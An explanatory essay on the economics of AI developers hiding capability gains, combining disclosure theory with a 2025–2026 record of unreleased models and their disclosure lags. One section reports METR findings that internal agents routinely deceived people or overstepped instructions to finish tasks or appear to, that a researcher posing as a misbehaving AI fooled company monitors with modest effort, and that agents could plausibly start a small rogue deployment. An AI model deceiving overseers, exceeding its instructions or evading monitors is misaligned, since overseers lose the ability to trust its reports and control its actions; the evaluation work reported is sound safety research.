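# Why AI developers might hide capability gains, and how hiding affects the race

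## What does it mean to hide a capability gain?

A *capability gain* is any increase in what an AI developer's best system can do, whether or not outsiders know of it. The developer can release the improved system as a product, describe it in public while keeping it in-house, or say nothing. An *internal model* is a system that the developer has built or uses but has not released. Rivals, investors and governments plan around what they believe the leading developers can do, so a gain that outsiders don't know about can leave those plans badly out of date. Economists studied this kind of problem long before it arose in AI, mostly in patent races and company accounts, and several of their models also apply to AI.

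### Four things a developer can keep back

"Hiding an advance" can mean withholding its existence, its size, the method behind it, or the developer's plans for it. A developer can easily disclose some of these and hide others. For example, a company can tell investors that it has a major result but give no figures, which reveals that the advance exists but not how large it is. It can also publish test scores, which reveal the size, without saying anything about how it trained the system.

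The method behind a gain differs from the other things a developer can hide because a rival can use it. Economists call knowledge that leaks in this way a *spillover*. *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm* considers a company deciding whether to reveal the size of an improvement to its production process. Learning the size discourages a competitor, because it shows that the competitor faces an efficient opponent. But the competitor also picks up part of the knowledge, which makes it more efficient and encourages it. Sometimes a company can reveal the size without revealing the method. Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, gives examples: a drug company publishes audited trial results without details of the drug, Samsung posts a video of a working folding phone, and SpaceX launches a rocket in public. An AI developer does much the same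 when it shows its system solving a hard problem.

A developer's plans for a model are the easiest thing to overlook. A rival might know that the developer has a strong internal model, and roughly how strong it is, but still misjudge its own position because it does not know whether the developer plans to sell the model, reserve it for a few customers or use it for further research.

A developer can withhold access to a model without hiding it. On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. According to *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026), Anthropic restricted general access, published summaries of the model's test results, and started a programme called Project Glasswing to help defenders patch the affected systems. Outsiders could not use the model, but they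 learned that it existed, something about how capable it was, and one thing Anthropic intended to do with it.

Hiding is hard to distinguish from ordinary delay. Even a developer with no secrets needs time to test a finished model, fix the problems it finds and find the computing capacity to serve it. The *deployment lag* is the time between a developer having a capability and outsiders being able to observe it. Hiding begins when the developer could easily tell outsiders but keeps quiet because of what they would do with the news. The difference is one of motive, which outsiders mostly cannot see. During the lag, a rival is equally wrong about the state of the field either way, so how far internal models are ahead of released ones matters even if nobody intends to deceive.

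### Races, beliefs and equilibrium

In economics, a *race* is a contest in which being first, or ahead, brings a competitor much more than being second. *Private information* is what a competitor knows about itself and others can only guess. Kocourek points out that the older literature on patent races mostly assumed that firms could always see each other's positions, which is a strange assumption about firms that do their research in secret.

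A small example shows how hiding an advance can protect a lab's lead. Lab B thinks there is a 40% chance that lab A has made an advance. B can keep to its schedule or bring its next training run forward, a response known as *pursuit*. Pursuit costs B 3 units of money. Moving early is worth 5 to B if A has advanced, because B is losing a valuable market, and only 1 if A has not. If B puts the probability of an advance at *p*, its expected gain from pursuit is 5*p* + (1 − *p*) − 3, or 4*p* − 2, which is positive only if *p* is above one half. At 40%, B stays on schedule. If A proves that it has advanced, *p* rises to 100%, B pursues, and A loses part of its lead.

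Suppose A keeps quiet whether or not it has advanced. B then learns nothing from A's silence, still puts the chance that A has advanced at 40%, and does not pursue. An advanced A has no reason to speak, and B has no reason to hurry. Economists call this an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no competitor gains by departing alone. A pattern in which an advanced A always announces is not an equilibrium, because B would take silence as proof that A had not advanced, and an advanced A could then escape pursuit by keeping quiet.

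A may also announce only some of its advances. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 40% chance that A has advanced, and A announces an advance half the time, perhaps to please investors. Out of 100 possible worlds, A has advanced and kept quiet in 20, and has nothing to announce in 60. If B hears nothing, it lowers its estimate to 20 in 80, or 25%. This revised probability is B's *posterior belief*. Much of the theory of secrecy is about how one competitor changes another's posterior belief by talking or staying quiet.

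This result depends on the numbers. Had B started at 60%, it would have pursued even if A stayed silent, and secrecy would have gained A nothing. The example also assumes that B can still catch up. Ding models two AI labs on the same assumption, and notes that news of an insurmountable lead would make the rival invest less, so a firm may want to announce it.

### Why silence usually gives a firm away

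According to the classic theory of disclosure, a firm with something to say will nearly always end up saying it, even though staying silent looks easy in the example.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, wanted to know what a law requiring sellers to disclose would add to a law that only forbids lying. He imagined a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the number. The seller may be vague but may not lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards. A claim that cannot be false because outsiders can check it is called a *verifiable disclosure*. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with even three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. If the seller says "at least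 six", there must be exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". Buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what they hear, and the seller, expecting this, tells them everything.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman discloses everything that bears on the purchase in every equilibrium where the buyer responds sensibly to each possible report.

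*Unravelling* is the process in which people come to read silence as bad news, until nearly everyone discloses. For example, suppose the quality of firms is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each firm knows its own quality and can prove it. Investors value a firm that proves its quality at that number, and a silent firm at the average quality of all the silent firms.

If every firm is silent, investors value each at 50, so any firm worth more than 50 gains by disclosing its quality. The remaining silent firms range from 0 to 50 and investors value them at 25, so every firm above 25 discloses too. This repeats until the average falls to zero. If disclosure costs 10, only firms above 60 gain by disclosing at first. The remaining firms average 30, so those above 40 disclose next, and fewer firms disclose in each later round.

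| Round | Silent firms, no cost | Investors' value | Silent firms, cost of 10 | Investors' value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0–100 | 50 | 0–100 | 50 |
| 1 | 0–50 | 25 | 0–60 | 30 |
| 2 | 0–25 | 12.5 | 0–40 | 20 |
| 3 | 0–12.5 | 6.25 | 0–30 | 15 |
| End | none | 0 | 0–20 | 10 |

The process stops at the firm that is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. If that firm has quality *x*, it nets *x* − 10 by disclosing and gets *x*/2, the average of all qualities from 0 to *x*, by staying silent. The two are equal at *x* = 20. *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999) gives the general rule that, when qualities are evenly spread, only firms with quality above twice the disclosure cost disclose, and none do once the cost reaches half the scale (50 here).

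### What stops the unravelling

Suijs remarks that governments compel firms to disclose information, which would be odd if firms volunteered everything. Economists have found several reasons why firms withhold some of it.

Cost is the oldest of these. The model with a fixed cost of disclosure comes from a 1983 paper by the accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia. The cost might be an auditor's fee, but in a later survey, *Essays on Disclosure* (2001), Verrecchia judges the most compelling version to be the cost of giving away proprietary information that competitors can use. For an AI developer, that could mean spillover or pursuit.

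A fixed cost does little to explain hidden breakthroughs. In the table, the worst fifth of firms stay silent, and every firm with a large advance discloses despite the cost of 10. To keep the best firms quiet, the cost has to rise with the size of the advance. Suppose disclosure costs a firm 60% of its quality, because competitors pursue better results harder. Then even a firm at 100 nets only 40 by disclosing, less than the 50 it gets when every firm is silent, so universal silence is an equilibrium. Ding similarly assumes that pursuit hurts an advanced AI lab more than a less advanced one, and finds that whenever warnings provoke pursuit, advanced labs publish their findings less often.

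Unravelling also requires outsiders to be sure that the firm has something to disclose. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not harm the firm's future earnings. One answer, which Verrecchia's survey credits to Dye, is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, so they cannot fully punish silence.

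Doubt about whether firms know their own quality has a large effect. On the same scale of 0 to 100, with no cost of disclosure, suppose each firm has only an even chance of knowing its quality. Firms that do not know must stay silent, and they are worth 50 on average. Informed firms then stay silent if their quality is below about 41. If 90% of firms know their quality, the cut-off falls to about 24, and it reaches zero only when investors are certain that every firm knows. This kind of doubt seems to fit AI research, where results arrive irregularly and six quiet months may mean a failed training run or a major success.

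The remaining reason is that more than one audience hears the same message. A developer might like investors to think it strong and a rival to think it weak, and a public statement reaches both. Alfred Wagenhofer modelled this in 1990, and Suijs sets the model out. A firm's disclosure raises its value in the market, but an opponent hears it too, and takes some hostile action if it believes the firm's value is above a threshold. Say that the threshold is 70, that the action costs the firm 50, and that disclosure itself is free. One equilibrium then looks like this:

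- Firms below 40 stay silent, because their news is poor.
- Firms between 40 and 70 disclose, since investors reward them and the rival leaves them alone.
- Firms between 70 and 90 stay silent. A firm at 80 that spoke would be worth 80 less 50, or 30, and silence is worth 40.
- Firms above 90 disclose and put up with the attack.

The silent firms average exactly 40, so the rival does not attack. Strong firms can hide only because weak firms are silent too. If only strong firms kept quiet, the rival would attack any firm that stayed silent. Of the models so far, this one comes closest to an AI developer hiding something good, but its result is fragile. In Wagenhofer's model, full disclosure is always an equilibrium as well, and the partly silent equilibrium exists only for some combinations of threshold and damage. Suijs finds that with even a small fixed cost of disclosure, full disclosure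 is no longer an equilibrium, and silence by every firm becomes possible.

### Nobody can prove that they have nothing

In all the unravelling stories, someone in the silent group doesn't want to be taken for the others and can prove the difference. That is why the seller with seven apples discloses rather than be taken for one with six, and why the firm at 51 discloses when silent firms are assumed to be at the average of 50.

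When a rival might try to catch up, a developer wants that rival to think it has made no breakthrough. Only developers that really have made none then have a reason to distinguish themselves from the silent ones, and they would have to prove it. Kocourek lets firms prove a breakthrough at will and without spillover, but writes that there is "no credible way to reveal not having made a breakthrough". Likewise, in Ding's model, a lab whose evaluation finds no verifiable evidence of danger can only stay silent, because it can neither issue a warning nor certify that there was nothing to find.

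In Grossman's terms, a demonstration can only establish that a developer has "at least" a certain capability. If a developer shows a system proving a theorem, we know it has a system that can do so. A system that fails to prove the theorem is very little evidence of the developer's limits, since the developer may have a better one. To establish "at most", an AI company would have to disclose every training run and every internal model, with some assurance that the list was complete. Milgrom acknowledged that his result depends on this kind of assurance, since it assumes that the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested modeling a salesman whose stock of information nobody can verify, but did not pursue the idea.

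Verrecchia's survey describes two firms selling in the same market, one of which has private information. If that firm stays silent, its competitor may infer that conditions favour producing more, and the competitor's extra output cuts into the silent firm's revenue. This can push the informed firm to disclose everything. The argument assumes that a firm facing poor conditions can prove that they are poor. A sales record might do that, but a laboratory has no comparable evidence that it has not made a discovery.

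Some laboratories that have made no gain would not say so even if they could. Kocourek cites work by Akcigit and Liu in which firms that abandon a dead-end project keep quiet about it, so that a rival goes on wasting money on it. Silence can therefore come from firms that have hit a dead end as well as from firms that are hiding a gain.

A developer that wants to look weak need only say nothing. Its rival is then left unsure, and the rival's suspicion can grow even without news. Kocourek models a race in which a firm needs two breakthroughs to win a patent and cannot reveal the first. The longer the race goes on, the more likely it is that the other firm has made its first breakthrough. But a firm that made one long ago would probably have won by now, and the race is still open. Each firm's belief that its rival has made the first breakthrough therefore rises steadily towards a level short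 of certainty.

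## How far ahead of released models are the internal ones?

A developer trying to estimate its rivals' hidden progress would want to know how long they usually have a model before outsiders hear of it. The answer depends partly on which step counts as the model's beginning. A developer first trains a model on a huge body of text (*pretraining*), then refines it, tests it and lets its own staff use it, and people count from any of these steps. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had trained its Sonnet model nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released one version of Sonnet seven months before he wrote and another three months before, so the model may have stayed internal for between two and nine months.

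### The record so far

The best-known example of a model kept secret for a long time is o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders say that OpenAI kept it secret for ten months, counting from November 2023, by which time a system called Q* existed, to the release of o1 in September 2024. The press reported the name Q* that November, but outsiders could not tell how good the system was. Buck and Anders also note that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023.

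In July 2025 OpenAI announced that a new model had reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, but kept the model in-house. A month later Delaney and Acharya (2025) wrote in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that OpenAI would not release the Olympiad model for months, even though the company had just launched GPT-5.

According to the Claude Mythos Preview system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests and risks), Anthropic first gave its staff an early version of the model on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour internal review. It kept the model secret for six weeks, then announced it on April 7 without making it available. The company's latest risk report at that point covered nothing more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, and the system card describes Mythos Preview as "significantly more capable" than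 that. During those six weeks, a rival relying on Anthropic's publications would have underestimated how far the company had advanced.

Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two forms of a newer model, released on June 9. Claude Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners. Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), went to everyone, with extra safeguards. When Fable 5 detects a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 scored far above Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks but only modestly above Mythos Preview. The June release therefore gave the public Anthropic's best model in most fields, but nothing close to the cybersecurity capability that Anthropic's staff had been using since the winter.

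Since the summer of 2026, much of the news about internal models has come from mathematics. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described work by "an unreleased research version of Claude" on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros of a certain function behave as the hypothesis predicts, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2%. Anthropic said it did not expect the techniques to lead to a full proof.

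In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced a proof of the hypothesis, found with Claude. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge also published millions of lines of code in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, reports that the Claude involved was again an unreleased research version, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems.

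Two other results came from internal Anthropic models that autumn. In October the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published faster algorithms for two classic problems, based on a proof by one of these models. On November 30 Anthropic published an internal Claude model's results on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers.

In the table, a system counts as disclosed once its developer confirmed it, since rumours often came earlier.

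| System | Existed internally | Disclosed | General release | What outsiders lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About August 2022 (end of pretraining) | March 2023 | March 2023 | Confirmation that it existed |
| OpenAI o1 | By November 2023, as Q* | September 2024 | September 2024 | Confirmation that it existed |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | By July 2025 | July 2025 | Still months away in August 2025 | Access |
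| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | None; a few partners only | Confirmation for six weeks, then access |
| Research version of Claude (zeta function) | By August 2026 | August 10, 2026 | Unreleased when disclosed | Access |
| Anthropic model behind the October algorithms | By October 2026 | October 2026 | Unreleased when disclosed | Access |
| Research version of Claude (Riemann proof) | By November 2026 | November 2026 | Unreleased when disclosed | Access |
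| Claude model behind the cryptography results | By November 2026 | November 30, 2026 | Unreleased when disclosed | Access |

OpenAI hid GPT-4 and o1 until it released them, and Anthropic hid Mythos Preview for six weeks. In every other row of the table, the developer told outsiders about the system and withheld only access. The table can't show that AI companies have mostly stopped hiding their advances, because it can't include models that are still secret.

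This can badly distort an estimate of the typical lag. Imagine a developer that builds ten models, announces eight of them after two months each, and keeps the other two quiet for two years. After one year, an outsider would find eight models and an average lag of two months, but the true average is 6.4 months. Outsiders rarely get a chance to count the models they have missed. They got one in July 2025, when a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal language models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as Delaney and Acharya recount. Many of the 52 may have been minor test versions, but the number gives some idea of how many models a developer can have that outsiders don't know about.

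The later rows also leave the size of the advance mostly unknown. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that Anthropic has a system at least that good at mathematics, but a rival can't learn from it how the system scores on tests in other fields, what it costs to run, or when Anthropic finished building it. The second column often reads "by" because that completion date is unknown. For the autumn models, the deployment lag could be a few days or most of a year.

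### What evaluators found inside four companies

Outsiders can learn more if a developer gives them access. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests AI systems. It takes no payment from AI companies for this work, though several have given it free use of their models. In May 2026 it published its first Frontier Risk Report, based on an exercise that METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates to February and March. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and some unpublished information, including how their staff used those models.

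METR wanted to know whether AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, could start a "rogue deployment" inside one of these companies. METR uses this term for a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It looked at what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the company's safeguards would stop them.

METR measured ability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. Agents did best where progress is easy to check, as in rewriting an existing program, finding security flaws or making code run faster. On these tasks, they completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

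On hard tasks, the agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken an egregious step to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the researcher had planned this in private notes, and METR thinks the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they could have read those notes.

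METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a very small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running if the company tried hard to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

These findings, which are about danger, establish that four competing companies were using agents that could do weeks of expert software work in early 2026. The evidence comes from people who had tested the agents themselves, but it doesn't measure how far released models trailed the internal ones. The findings were around two months old by the time the public read them. METR argues for assessing a whole company periodically, instead of the usual practice of assessing each model when it goes on sale. Mythos Preview supports this argument, because Anthropic's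 staff were using the model for six weeks before it was announced, and it never had a general release to trigger an assessment.

### What employees told Axios

By November 2026, people inside the companies were describing a larger lead. More than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything on sale, and that recent breakthroughs had shocked the companies' own researchers. None of the models had yet passed human ability in virtually every field.

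The sources said that the companies were struggling to make these models safe enough to release, and that many employees no longer believed it was possible. Staff were debating whether to keep the most advanced models for internal use only. Some thought the companies should stop training new ones altogether. A compromise would be to keep an advanced model in-house but sell products built on it for particular fields, such as science or business.

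OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more security work. As Mills reports the replies, neither company disputed that the internal models are far ahead.

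Two dozen sources are a lot for a story like this, and the autumn's mathematical results are consistent with what they said. But "far more powerful" doesn't specify the size of the lead. Alarmed employees are presumably more willing to talk to a reporter than their colleagues, and people who work on a model may overrate it. The article is good evidence that a substantial lead existed in November 2026, but weak evidence of how many months it was.

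### Does competition force companies to release?

In their essay, written after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Buck and Anders argue that insiders know surprisingly little that outsiders don't. Buck guesses that a job at a leading AI company is as useful as a crystal ball that shows the information outsiders will have in two and a half months. The median answer from company staff Buck asked was similar.

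Their reason, as far as model capabilities go, is competition. A company that holds back a finished model loses customers to rivals with a similar one, so companies now release models fairly soon after training and testing them. OpenAI could keep GPT-4 internal for seven months because the company was well ahead, and Buck and Anders doubt that it could do the same again. They add that employees learn only their own company's secrets, and often not all of them. Staff at American AI companies seem to have been as surprised as everyone else by the quality of DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model.

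The estimate covers everything that would help someone make AI safer, not just the abilities of new models. Buck thinks the most valuable inside knowledge concerns safety training, followed by the abilities of new models. The estimate also assumes a researcher with many friends in the industry who regularly hears rumours, so an ordinary investor or official would be further behind. A rival developer might not be, since some AI companies are apparently good at tracking gossip about each other.

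Events in 2026 support part of this, since information came out quickly, at least about the advances we know of. Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview six weeks after staff began using it, which Buck and Anders cite as a reason outsiders were not badly uninformed. It began selling a stronger model to the public 15 weeks after staff first used Mythos Preview, though with the cybersecurity abilities blocked. If the typical lag in *information* is what matters, an estimate of two and a half months still looks reasonable.

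The link between competition and release has held up less well. Anthropic and OpenAI compete intensely, yet both have strong models they haven't released. Outsiders heard about these models because the companies chose to publish results, and a company can stop publishing much more easily than it can stop selling products. Delaney and Acharya predicted in 2025 that companies would keep more of their best systems internal as those systems became useful for AI research. Buck and Anders also expect the information gap to widen if one company pulls solidly ahead by using its AI to speed up its own research, since it would then feel less pressure to release.

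METR returned to Anthropic for about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, to study internal data and interview staff. It found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Chan and Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason. They also compared Anthropic's public risk report of August with a private version and other unpublished data, and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". So in August outsiders knew that Anthropic had an unreleased model that was remarkably good at mathematics, but they had a misleading picture of how fast the company was progressing.

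METR corrected that picture in early November, within weeks of the end of the study, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report gives METR's conclusions, but it discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep that evidence from speeding up other developers. It is much less clear whether Anthropic was solidly ahead of its rivals, which is the other half of Buck and Anders's condition. OpenAI had announced in September that one of its models had helped solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

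### The same lag, a larger gap

The difference in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. Delaney and Acharya cite METR's 2025 finding that GPT-5 had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and that the length of such tasks had been doubling roughly every seven months. If internal models stay three and a half months ahead, which is half a doubling, they can handle tasks about 1.4 times as long as released models can. When released models manage two hours, internal ones manage about 2.8, a difference of 50 minutes. Three doublings later, released models manage 16 hours and internal ones nearly 23, so the difference has grown to more than six and a half hours of work with the same lag and ratio.

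The ratio also grows if progress speeds up. With a lag of *L* months and a doubling time of *D* months, internal models handle tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long as released ones do. If the lag is three and a half months, shortening the doubling time from seven months to three and a half raises the ratio from about 1.4 to 2. When released models could handle 16-hour tasks, internal models could then handle 32-hour tasks.

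METR's autumn findings suggest that something like this is happening. Chan and Huamani quote METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark results improved about as much over the past year as over the two years before October 2025. If the pace has doubled, a four-month lag now covers as much progress as an eight-month lag used to, and Anthropic would have to release its models twice as quickly to keep the gap the same. Faster research doesn't necessarily make safety testing faster, and OpenAI's new requirements may make it slower.

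The doubling is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's report, gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace and notes that the acceleration is hard to see without data from internal models. METR warned that the acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. It also warned that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent figures look better by comparison. At 1.3 times the earlier pace, the four-month lag would equal a little over five months of progress at the old pace.

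Some of the gap between what AI companies and their customers can do would remain even if companies released every model the day they finished it. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who estimates that AI companies run their systems with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. The figure is loose, but a company that can run thousands of copies of a model on one problem will get results that a customer with the same model cannot.

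## What does an AI developer gain and lose by staying silent?

AI companies have different reasons for restricting access to a model than for keeping it secret. A company can do the first without the second, as Anthropic did when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but restricted access to it.

### Reasons to lock a model up

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. A rival sends a strong model many questions, then trains its own weaker model to give similar answers. In February 2026 Anthropic complained of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns by three Chinese laboratories, and OpenAI had made similar complaints before, according to *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (2026). The surest defence is to deny likely copiers any access to the model.

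Copying a model requires its answers, so a developer can announce that the model exists without giving anyone anything to copy. The developer can also keep selling a product without releasing that model. One doctoral student told Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, that companies would distill their best models themselves and sell only the cheaper copies. A rival could distill those copies too, but would probably gain less from them.

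Selling a model also uses computing power that the developer could spend on research. Anthropic was short of computing power in the spring of 2026. It limited how much customers could use Claude at busy times, and charged five times as much for Mythos Preview as for Opus 4.6, which was then its best public model. A former employee of a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of computing power might do as much research as $1 million in salaries. If that is right, a company that could sell the same computing power to customers for $300,000 would do better to keep it, provided it can afford to wait for the research to pay off. But scarcity alone is a weak reason to keep a model off the market, because the company could raise the price until demand fell to what it can supply, and it is hardly a reason to stay silent about the model.

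A developer that restricts access to its newest model can also win back customers from other software firms. Many businesses use applications such as Cursor, a coding tool that lets them switch between models from different developers. The makers of these applications can't easily support a model they can't access, so customers who want it may move to the developer's own tools.

### Reasons to say nothing

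A developer that fears spillover or pursuit has a reason to keep quiet about the advance itself. There is fairly good evidence that developers fear spillover. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former DeepMind researchers said the lab had grown wary of publishing anything that might help competitors, according to *On closed-door AI safety research*. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions to METR's November 2026 report.

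The fear of pursuit is harder to document, because a company hiding an advance to avoid pursuit could not say so without revealing the advance. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR could not share forecasts of future models' test results, among other things. Such a forecast would give a rival little help in building a model, but it would show how far Anthropic expected to get, which could help the rival decide whether to hurry. Anthropic said only that the redacted information could "accelerate" other developers, which might mean either spillover or pursuit.

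In mid-2026 the US government gave developers another reason to stay silent. The White House asked OpenAI to delay a broad release of its GPT-5.6 model, and OpenAI released it in stages instead. A similar directive had forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Axios reported in *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 on a limited basis after Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress". David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief AI adviser, warned that such restrictions could make America lose its lead over China. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, called them "hugely bearish", since investors may pay less for a company if officials can delay its best products.

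These steps seem to reward developers who say less. Both interventions concerned models that were on sale or about to be. If a developer had kept a model with the same capability in-house and said nothing about it, the White House would have had no release to delay, and the developer could have kept using the model for its own research.

Hiding a capability is also risky. Suppose a government delay does a developer 10 units of harm, and disclosing a dangerous capability leads to a delay half the time, so disclosure does 5 units of harm on average. Suppose also that a hidden model has a 20% chance of being discovered, and that an angry government then does 20 units of harm. Silence does 4 units of harm on average, which is slightly better than disclosure. If the chance of discovery is 30%, silence does 6 units and is worse. News of unreleased models does leak. Fortune (2026) reported on Mythos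 weeks before Anthropic announced it, after blog posts mentioning the model turned up in a publicly accessible data store. One researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that if a company tried to keep a model that could automate AI research to itself, "the FBI would raid them".

Lutnick's letter suggests that cooperation helped Anthropic get Mythos 5 back, which favours openness. The balance between the gains and losses of silence probably depends on whether officials look at internal models or only at products, and on what the law requires developers to report.

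Anthropic treats the government as a serious threat to its business. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights possible nationalization and a fight with the Pentagon among the risks in the company's share prospectus. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a national security risk after the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose. That fight was about terms of use, so silence about capabilities would not have prevented it.

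### What a developer gets for talking

Revenue is the most obvious reward for openness, but a developer has to release a model to earn it. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that AI companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year", and can do so only if investors see revenue growing. In September 2026, with its prospectus nearly ready, Anthropic promised customers that its new models' safeguards would interfere with 85% fewer medical and biology questions. Meanwhile, OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its new Astra model might block legitimate work, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

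A developer can gain most of the other rewards by announcing a model without releasing it. When Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to a short list of companies, JPMorgan Chase was the only bank included. Within days, the board of an Asian bank had called in its chief executive to explain how the bank could get access. The US treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve summoned the biggest American banks to discuss the risks. An article in Fortune said that withholding the model could benefit a company that was preparing to sell shares.

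Recruits also notice a company's reputation. The State of AI, a news site, reports that a man named Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. Secrecy can put off scientists who want credit for their work, and one former DeepMind scientist complained to the Financial Times that the company now cared more about products than about sharing results.

A company that wants to influence policy also needs evidence to show. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic voluntarily shared previously unpublished internal data, reporting among other things that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. The same month, days after confidentially filing to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if the company's global peers agreed, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets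 It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

These rewards go to developers that people believe are ahead, whether or not they are. Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous. OpenAI faced similar suspicions in 2019, when it withheld its full GPT-2 model for fear that people would use it to write convincing fake text. It released the model later that year, with little visible harm. Some of the more sceptical researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues said that AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate because they answer to investors rather than scientific reviewers.

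An announcement therefore doesn't prove an advance, but it is strong evidence when outsiders can check it, as they can with a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The figure for code is much weaker evidence, because outsiders can't verify it and a company can ship more code without building better models.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its earlier range of $70 to $78, and they began trading on November 19, 2026. *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) calls it the largest share offering in history.

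US law does not require a listed company to tell investors everything they would like to know. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over lies and half-truths under the main anti-fraud rule, but not over pure silence. The Court's example of a half-truth was a child who eats a whole cake and tells his parents he had dessert. Listed companies must promptly report certain events, such as a bankruptcy or a serious cyberattack, but a research breakthrough is not one of them. Their regular reports must also describe known trends that are likely to have a material effect on the business, meaning one that a reasonable investor would probably think important. An AI company might therefore have to mention a large advance in those reports, though the rule leaves much to managers' judgment.

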